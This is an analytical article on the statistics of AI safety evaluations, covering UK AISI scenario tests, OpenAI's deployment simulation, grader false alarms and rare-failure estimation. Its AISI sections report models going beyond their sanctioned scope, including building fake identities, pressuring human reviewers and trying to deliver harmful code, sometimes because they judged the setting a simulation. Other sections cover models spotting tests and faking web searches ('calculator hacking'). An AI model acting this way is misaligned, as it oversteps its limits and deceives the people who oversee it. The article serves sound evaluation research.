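Oversampling is also a poor explanation for the gap. Suppose the ten selected scenarios failed 52% of the time in both versions of the test, and the rest failed about 7.6% of the time, giving an overall rate of 12%. To reach a pooled rate of 29% without any change in the model's behaviour, the ten would need almost half of all the runs. Nothing in AISI's account suggests this. OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of scenarios, but its totals of 499 and 500 fit 100 scenarios with five runs each. Neither publication states that AISI used the same scenarios in both versions, so different scenarios could still explain part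 of the gap.

The clearest documented difference is in the simulation. Souly and colleagues write that in early versions of the test, including the one used for the system card, Astra often recognised that its environment was not real. They then gave the auditor tools for details it used to get wrong, such as hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents). They also told the auditor to watch for the tested model spotting an error, and to replace the faulty output.

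These changes could have raised or lowered the rate. Astra sometimes said an attack was acceptable because it was in a simulation, and if that belief caused attacks, making the simulation more realistic should have reduced them. But faults in the simulation, such as a website that doesn't work properly, can stop an attack partway, so repairing them would let more attacks reach the final stage. The rate rose, but AISI changed several things together, so the rise is weak evidence about either effect.

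In one of these changes, Souly and colleagues gave the auditor more turns than usual so that it could go back and fix mistakes. Since some runs ended while the model was still trying to progress, a higher turn limit alone might raise the rate. They don't report the turn limit for the version behind the system card.

The two figures may also count different events. OpenAI's 60 runs are those in which Astra "exhibits this behavior", which follows a description of several malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks. If the 60 include runs that went no further than a fake identity, attempted deliveries increased by more than the rise from 12% to 29%. AISI may also have changed its judges and their instructions. AISI could separate these effects by running the old and new simulations on the same scenarios, with the same turn limit and judges, but neither publication includes such a comparison.

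### What clearer instructions changed

The effect of wording is easier to isolate, because in each publication AISI changed the instructions and compared the results. The agents in the July incident had internet access, but OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told them how they could use it. The standard instructions in the September report list certain networks, but not the public internet, as in scope. For the clarified version, AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope."

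On the ten selected scenarios, the rate fell from 52% to 8%, a factor of about six. In the system card, the stronger wording cut the rate by a factor of 30. The two tests could still have the same underlying effect, because the lower rates come from only four failures in the ten scenarios and two in the system card. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 2.4 to 17 times in the ten scenarios and 7 to 122 times in the system card.

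AISI's September report gives no rate for the clarified wording over all 100 scenarios. The 8% is not an estimate of that rate, because it comes from ten scenarios selected for frequent failures. Those ten are a tenth of the scenarios, so they add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, which would be 0.8% if the other ninety never failed. If the failure rate in the other ninety fell by the same factor as in the ten, which would take it from 27% to about 4%, the overall rate would be between 4% and 5%. The system card's 0.4% is below both figures, but it comes from the earlier simulation.

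### Choosing scenarios by their results

When testers pick the scenarios with the most failures, they pick scenarios that failed often partly by chance. Suppose all 100 scenarios truly fail 20% of the time. After five runs each, about six scenarios will have failed three or more times, and about twenty others will have failed twice. The ten with the most failures will show an average rate of about 53%. If the testers run those ten again, the rate will return to about 20%, their true rate.

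AISI's 52% is almost the same as the figure in this example, so it matters whether AISI also used the 50 runs behind it to choose the scenarios. The runs appear to be fresh. Souly and colleagues chose the ten scenarios from early testing, then improved the simulation and ran every scenario five times for the reported results, though they don't state outright that no early run was reused. If the runs were fresh, the ten scenarios really were worse than average for Astra. Ten ordinary scenarios with a failure rate of 29% would produce about 15 failures in 50 runs, and if the runs were independent, the chance of 26 or more failures (52%) would be less than one in a thousand.

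The same issue affects the comparison between the two wordings. If AISI had reused the runs it used to choose the ten scenarios, the rate under the new wording would have fallen somewhat even if the wording made no difference. This could not explain the whole drop, because 4 failures in 49 runs (8%) would be a clear improvement even if the true rate under the original instructions was only 29%.

Fresh runs remove the bias from chance failures in the first runs, but comparisons with other models are still unfair because the scenarios were chosen for one model's failures. Suppose two models each fail 60% of the time in 20 of the 100 scenarios and 10% of the time in the other 80, and the scenarios that are hard for one are unrelated to those that are hard for the other. Both models have an overall failure rate of 20%. If testers run the first model five times on each scenario, choose its ten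 worst, and then run both models again on those ten, the expected failure rates are about 58% for the first model and 20% for the second. More runs would measure this misleading gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

AISI reports that in the ten scenarios it chose for Astra, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In 44% of runs, Astra treated an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement as permission. Astra exceeded its instructions most often in these ten scenarios, so the figures can't be assumed to hold across all 100 scenarios.

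AISI also made a separate set of scenarios without the opening summaries, this time selecting for high rates of out-of-scope behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol, which would tend to make that model look worse compared with Astra. Souly and colleagues warn that rates from this set are not comparable with the main ones, because the simulation and the scenarios also differed. They used the set only to check that Astra's behaviour did not depend entirely on the summaries. Astra still took a range of unsanctioned actions without them.

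### Comparing Astra with earlier models

The 29% and the 6% probably cover the same 100 scenarios. If so, the selection of ten does not bias the comparison, because both figures include all 100. The gap is about 23 points, with an interval of roughly 18 to 27 if the runs were independent, so chance is again unlikely to explain it. AISI published only totals, so readers can't make a paired comparison.

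Even with a fair set of scenarios, the runs themselves may differ. The auditor can return a run to an earlier point and try a different approach. Souly and colleagues say it did this occasionally, for example after the tested model noticed a mistake in the simulation. A run reset this way counts once in the total, although it contains more than one attempt at part of the scenario.

Suppose a model notices a mistake in half of its runs, and that it attacks in 10% of those runs and in 40% of the runs where everything looks real. Without resets, its overall attack rate would be 25%. If the auditor used resets to repair every mistake, the rate would be 40%. Resets would not change the rate for a model that never noticed mistakes, and they would lower it for a model that attacks more readily when it notices one.

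In a manual analysis, Souly and colleagues found that Astra reasoned about the simulation more often than the other two models, so the auditor may have reset its runs more often. They don't report how many resets each model had, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. Resets are useful here because a rate from runs with visible errors is also hard to interpret, but a comparison between models should include the number of resets for each.

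The turn limit can lower the reported rates. A run that ends before the model tries to deliver harmful code counts as a pass, whether the model had decided against an attack or was still working on one. Many of Astra's runs ended at the fake-identity stage, after it repeatedly failed to get past the simulated sign-up checks. Souly and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds on what longer runs would show. Because the models work at different speeds, the same turn limit can also lower one model's rate more than another's.

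The ranking of models also depends on the type of scenario. In another test in its system card, OpenAI planted a second, easier target that was off limits in the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. At the highest reasoning setting and without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI, in contrast, found Astra more likely to exceed its limits. Both results can be correct, because attacking a planted service inside an exercise is a different act from deceiving outside software developers. Neither test shows which model is generally more likely to stay within its instructions.

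### The extension to eight models

Later in 2026, AISI ran the same evaluation on eight models, including Astra. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver harmful code. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic models, and the others are OpenAI's. The intervals below are calculated from the rounded rates, again treating the runs as independent.

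| Model | Runs per scenario | Rate | 95% interval | Runs that hit the context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 60% | 56–64% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% | 27–37% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8% | 5–13% | 153 of 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 7% | 5–10% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 1% | 0.4–2.3% | 6 of 500 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1–1.9% | 2 of 300 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0% | 0–1.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0% | 0–0.8% | 0 |

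Astra's rate is close to the earlier 29%, and the difference could easily be chance. AISI has now run GPT-5.5 on all 100 scenarios, up from a smaller subset in September, and found no attempted deliveries in 500 runs. However, it ran GPT-5.5 at a slightly lower reasoning setting than the other models.

The difference in the number of runs per model doesn't bias the rates, because each model's runs were divided equally among the scenarios. It also affects precision less than the totals suggest. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, Astra's 300 runs give about as much precision as 188 independent runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 500 give about as much as 227.

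For Opus 4.8, the larger uncertainty comes from runs that ended early. Its context limit, the amount of text it can process at once, was one million tokens (word fragments). AISI didn't let the models summarise their work and continue after reaching their context limits. Opus 4.8 reasoned at much greater length than the others, and 153 of its 200 runs hit the context limit before the turn limit. Järviniemi and colleagues kept these runs in the total and warn that longer runs could have produced a higher rate.

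The earlier stages give an idea of how much higher Opus 4.8's rate could have been. The model created a fake identity in 54 runs, or 27%, but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 11. In the other models, the rates for these two stages were closer together, which suggests that the context limit cut off some of Opus 4.8's attacks. If all 54 runs had led to an attempted delivery, the rate would have been 27%, similar to Astra's, instead of 8%. The model might also have created an identity in more runs if they had been longer, so even 27% isn't a strict upper limit. Leaving out the 153 runs wouldn't solve the problem, because the model reasoned more briefly in the remaining 47, and those may be unusual in other ways. The order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the table therefore means little.

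The rates can be hard to interpret even for models that never reached the limit. The 200-turn limit counts the auditor's turns, and the tested model usually gets fewer. In runs where the auditor used all 200, the tested model's median number of turns ranged from 146 for Astra to 196 for Mythos 5. The extra turns may have helped Mythos 5 reach the final stage more often, but they can't explain why Astra's rate was so much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because no model had a lower median than Astra.

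A model's awareness of the test could bias its rate in either direction. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in under 10%. If Astra attacked because it thought no real person could be harmed, its 32% attack rate overstates how often it would attack in a real exercise. But models that recognise a test of their behaviour may act more cautiously than usual. Mythos 5 considered that its behaviour might be being tested in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 reflects better training or better recognition of tests, and more runs of the same scenarios wouldn't settle the question.

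A low rate can also reflect obstacles in the scenarios. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did not go through with an attack, the main explanation in their reasoning was that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the explanation was mostly practical difficulties, such as having to create an account. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the same rate for Opus 5.5, and it might rise in scenarios where the attack is easier.

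## OpenAI's difficult prompts compared with a sample of real use

AISI wrote its scenarios to provoke attacks, so its rates can't be converted into rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI has published rates for both difficult prompts and ordinary use of the same models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of its replies to a set of difficult prompts. Its forecast for replies in ChatGPT was 0.047%, about 450 times lower.

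The 21% comes from Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. According to the card, error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. The 0.047% comes from deployment simulation, in which OpenAI samples real conversations at random and has the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares both designs with what OpenAI's models did after release.

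### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Testers sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as the testers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
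4. For each kind on the updated list, the testers fix a grader, meaning a judge model and its instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the testers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Each sampled message is run once, so every run tests a new scenario. The result is a rate per reply. It does not measure the share of conversations that go wrong, because a conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one.

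Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before replying. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The graders looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine mostly concern deceptive behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search.

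The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and tests in early March 2026, before release. It improved the simulation in April and revised the forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the measured rates.

Simulated conversations also look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% as tests in six groups of traditional evaluations.

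### Forecasts and outcomes

Nine of the disallowed-content categories have results from both the difficult prompts and the sample of real use. The table shows the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, with real-use rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast for GPT-5.4 in use | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |
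| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.5 | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.9 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.5 | 5.0 → 3.7 |

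GPT-5.4's failure rate on Challenging Prompts is about 60 times its rate in real use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts one rate into the other.

With nine categories and three launches, there were 27 cases in which to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was correct in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9.

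The gap between 12 and 7 correct predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two designs disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, all in two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. Simulation was right in all five. In the three extremism cases, no model had failed on any Challenging Prompt, so the set predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without these three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Even if all 13 cases were independent, a two-sided paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for a 5-to-0 split. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, credits the result to the GPT-5.4 study, but the result pools three launches. For GPT-5.4 alone, both designs got the direction right in 7 of 9 categories.

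Challenging Prompts can't directly predict the size of a rate, so Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the rate in use for three earlier models. They used these lines to forecast GPT-5.4's rates. Simulation had a lower error than these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories.

The team scored each forecast by how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. If neither design were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these produce an average advantage for simulation at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.0469. But the team does not treat this result as confirmatory, because it had found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Almost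 all of the advantage comes from three categories. In one of them, non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on Challenging Prompts, and the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies when the measured rate was 11.4.

Simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's failure rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It had the lower error in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This split favours simulation because it sets aside the categories in which "no change" was nearly right. Testers also can't make the split before release, when they have only the forecast. In the published figures, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least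 1.5, and in three of these the rate moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

Across 60 forecasts for three launches, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably reflects stable differences between categories, since some are about a hundred times as common as others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation with measured rates of about 0.88 for the simulation forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

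### Where the simulation went wrong

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The rate forecast from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

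To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This kept the model and conversations the same, so any remaining gap came from differences between the simulation and the product. These differences explained most of the large errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects the differences came from the software it used to generate replies, which was not the same as ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this.

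Tools are a more lasting difficulty, because a simulated browser or file system has to return what the real one would have returned. In a trial on employees' coding tasks, the team used a second language model to generate the tools' results and a third to pick out the real transcript from each pair of real and simulated ones. The third model chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, and Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

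Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Measured rates also often varied more from week to week within a single release than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its products after launch. A forecast that was accurate for one fortnight could therefore be wrong for the next.

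### Zero counts and the smallest detectable rate

Some categories are so rare that a sample may contain no failures. The ratio between a forecast and a measured rate is then infinite or undefined, and a forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty if one failure occurred. Williams and colleagues avoid these problems with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K failures in N replies with (K + ½)/(N + 1). If there are no failures in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

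When counts are this low, the smoothing correction partly determines the result. If failures rise from zero to two in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate rises fivefold, from 0.25 to 1.25 per 100,000. With Laplace smoothing, an equally standard correction that adds twice as much, the rise would be threefold. The largest change in the published results, a 17.9-fold rise in extremism from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, starts from 0.1 per 100,000, or one case per million replies. The true rate could also be higher than the smoothed rate. By the 3/n bound, zero failures in 200,000 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000, six times the smoothed figure.

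The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT at or above about 0.003% of replies. It derived this threshold from the sample size, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that its audit would recognise any that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind expected to appear 20 times just meets this condition, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000.

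The audit found nothing new. A behaviour just under the threshold could still occur almost 29 times a day in a product that produces a million replies daily. The assumption that the audit detects any behaviour that appears ten times also has little support so far. The only evidence for it is that the audit, applied retrospectively to a simulated launch of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking, which was unusually common in that model.

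*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives a different limit, saying that the simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average. One case is enough to notice a known behaviour if the grader catches it, but far too few to estimate its rate.

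### Why a ranking on difficult prompts can reverse in use

Suppose that one in every 1,000 real requests is of a kind that testers know to be difficult. An old model fails on 40% of these and on 0.02% of all other requests. A new model fails on 20% of the difficult requests and 0.05% of the others. On a test of difficult requests, the new model fails half as often as the old one. In a million real requests, the old model fails about 600 times, 400 of them on difficult requests. The new model fails about 700 times, 200 of them on difficult requests, because it got worse on the other requests, which the test leaves out.

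When testers build a prompt set from past failures, a developer that fixes known failures will improve on those prompts first, and the improvement may not extend to requests that nobody collected. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on Challenging Prompts but only by about a seventh in the sample of real use.

Unsafe replies can also become less common in a test with difficult prompts while becoming more common in real use. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model, with simulated users who try to provoke such replies. The share of unsafe replies in that test fell from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate in ChatGPT rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies. Deployment simulation also failed to predict the rise, forecasting a rate of 10.6.

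The choice of prompts also affects which models a comparison favours. A set built from earlier models' failures tends to make those models look worse than they are on average, as with the ten scenarios that AISI picked for GPT-6 Astra. Testers sometimes remove easy prompts as well. For the GPT-5.2 release, OpenAI dropped the jailbreak test examples on which all its models had been consistently safe, because most scores were already near the maximum. The shortened test would not show whether a later model had started to fail on those examples.

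Inverse-probability weights can't repair the ranking, because conversations that earlier models handled well had no chance of entering Challenging Prompts.

### What difficult prompts do better

Difficult prompts produce far more failures per reply than ordinary use. At the measured rates, collecting 100 harassment failures from GPT-5.4 takes about 480 replies to Challenging Prompts or about 158,000 replies to ordinary users. A tester can therefore use difficult prompts to check whether an update fixed a known weakness, with high statistical power and far fewer replies.

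Difficult prompts are also the better choice for severe failures that almost never occur. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but have not yet done this.

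Deployment simulation also replays what past users typed and regenerates only one reply, so it can't adequately test how a model handles an attacker who responds to each refusal with a new approach. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but most conversations in those trials were ordinary. If a new model has abilities that earlier ones lacked, old conversations may contain no requests that use them.

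OpenAI tests its models on both difficult prompts and a sample of real use. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use and from human testers acting as attackers. This result supports a claim about hard cases but doesn't establish how often either model fails for customers.

### Grader errors when failures are rare

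Both designs rely on graders that make mistakes, and a grader that is reliable on difficult prompts can be unreliable on ordinary ones. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The table shows how this grader would perform on a million replies from two populations.

| | Ordinary use | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
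| Bad replies | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Bad replies flagged | 900 | 450,000 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are false | 53% | 0.1% |
| True failure rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Measured failure rate | 0.19% | 45% |

Almost all of the grader's flags on the difficult prompts are correct, but in ordinary use about half are false and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. A tester who checked the grader only on the difficult prompts would greatly overestimate how precise its flags are in ordinary use.

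False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a new model halved the true rate in ordinary use from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall only from 0.19% to 0.145%, about a quarter. The correction that Dobi and colleagues give for Pinterest's labels would recover the true rates if the testers knew the false-alarm rate precisely. If they believed it was 0.15% when it was actually 0.1%, they would correct the measured 0.19% to 0.04%, less than half the true rate of 0.1%.

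OpenAI's graders must have false-alarm rates below 0.1% in most categories. A rate of 0.1% would by itself produce about 100 flags per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate for hate was 39. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would make about half of those 39 flags false. Testers would need about 15,000 harmless replies without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a grader's rate was below 0.02%. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they don't report false-alarm rates on ordinary conversations.

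Comparing forecasts with rates measured after release doesn't reveal false flags, because both rely on the same graders. If half the flags were false in both cases, a forecast could match the measured rate almost exactly while both were double the true rate.

The classifier that labelled conversations as tests caught nearly all the tests but wrongly flagged 5.4% of real conversations, often because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. About 5% of its flags would be false in an even mixture of tests and real conversations, but about 98% would be false if only one conversation in 1,000 were a test.

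The calculation assumes that harmless replies are equally easy to judge in both populations, which may not be true because a difficult set contains many borderline cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent failure rate for hate on Challenging Prompts of 5.7% for GPT-5.4 and 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated the GPT-5.5 score and attributed it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A false-alarm rate measured in one population can therefore be too high or too low for another.

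Errors may also differ between models, so comparing the models' rates may not cancel them out. GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4 in simulated ChatGPT use. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in this category, possibly more often for one model than the other.

People have to read flagged replies from real use to find out what share of flags are false. A random sample of 200 would give that share to within about 7 percentage points. Missed failures are much harder to find. In the example, the grader misses 100 bad replies among the about 998,000 it doesn't flag, so a person would have to read about 10,000 unflagged replies, on average, to find one.

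## Failures too rare to count directly

Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in the public benchmark AdvBench. By the 3/n bound, its failure rate on requests like these is probably below about 0.6%. Developers often want to claim more, for example that a new model fails half as often as its predecessor. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports such claims.

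### What a clean result shows

Kaur compares a riskier hypothesis, that the model fails at some rate p, with a safer one, that it fails at rate p/2. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. The odds on the riskier hypothesis after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. For n independent prompts without a failure, the ratio is ((1−p)/(1−p/2))^n.

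If p is 1%, finding no failures in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.073, which lowers the probability of the riskier hypothesis from 50% to 7%. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. The table shows how many prompts without a failure it takes to shift the odds by a given factor.

| Shift towards the safer hypothesis | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
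| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How far the odds must shift to justify a decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the odds of safety to rise a hundredfold before approving release.

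The ratio shows only which of the two hypotheses fits better. When p is 1%, the chance of no failures on 520 prompts is 0.5% under the riskier hypothesis and 7% under the safer one. Both chances are low, so if there are no failures, the true rate is probably below both hypothesized rates. Even a single failure would favour the safer hypothesis, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures. When p is 0.1%, a single failure favours the riskier hypothesis by about 1.5 to 1.

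Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that a single result could shift the odds within the testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is zero failures. Zero failures on 100,000 prompts can't double the odds if the failure rate is below about one in 72,000. For failures that rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

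All these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent, and near-duplicates are not. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the ratio for p = 1% weakens from 0.073 to about 0.25. If all ten versions always got the same result, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to 52, and the ratio would be 0.77, no better than for p = 0.1% with independent prompts. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so the table's ratios are too low for it. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the formula corrects for this only roughly.

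### Making the failure common

If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, testers need about a million runs to see ten failures, and the resulting estimate still has a standard error of about a third of its value. The alternative to direct counting is to change the model or its inputs so that failures become common, measure the new failure rate, and use it to estimate the original one.

Importance sampling is the established way to estimate a model's failure rate from an altered model's outputs. Testers draw outputs from the altered model and weight each failure by the probability that the original model would write that exact output, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The average over all runs, counting safe ones as zero, equals the original model's failure rate in expectation. Pinterest's inverse-probability weights work on the same principle.

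The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely produces the original model's most common failures. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, A with probability 0.002% and B with probability 0.008%, for a total of 0.01%. The altered model produces A in 25% of runs but B in only 0.001%. In 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 runs, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining batch, one B with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.8%, or 80 times the true rate. The estimates match the true rate only when averaged over many batches.

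In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the idea to small language models with one, two or four layers. They altered the inputs instead of the model. They drew random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a string would make the model choose a particular next token. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To learn the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings from each source, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

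Importance sampling did best. It favoured input tokens that pushed the model towards the target output, then corrected the estimate for that bias. But the test covered only single-token outputs from a model that always picks its most likely token, and the input tokens were independent. Wu and Hilton call this setup unrealistic because a developer could block a dangerous single token. The failures that worry developers usually take many tokens to write.

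The methods' scores were also somewhat inflated. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Wu and Hilton needed the adjustment partly because importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. One method tended to overestimate, so it did well when underestimates mattered more.

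Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, extended importance sampling to whole replies. They added a fixed vector to each model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that was less likely to refuse, then reweighted that version's replies to estimate the original model's failure rate. On 313 harmful questions, these estimates broadly matched direct counts from 10,000 replies per question while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the rarest failures, 10,000 replies are too few to check the estimates.

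For still rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to produce the event, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original. In the tests with the most reliable reference values, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training, for probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. But its estimates were imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, 5% of estimates of events rarer than one in ten million were typically off by a factor of about 16 or more.

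### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often have versions of a model from before and after safety training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between two such versions to make failures common. In their main example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completes a line of Python code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret, instead of calling a function whose running time reveals nothing about it. Both the base model and a version fine-tuned (trained further) on secure code fail so rarely that 2,000 runs of either usually contain no failure.

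**Amplify.** At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and fine-tuning raises some of these and lowers others. ALE reverses the change and exaggerates the reversal:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

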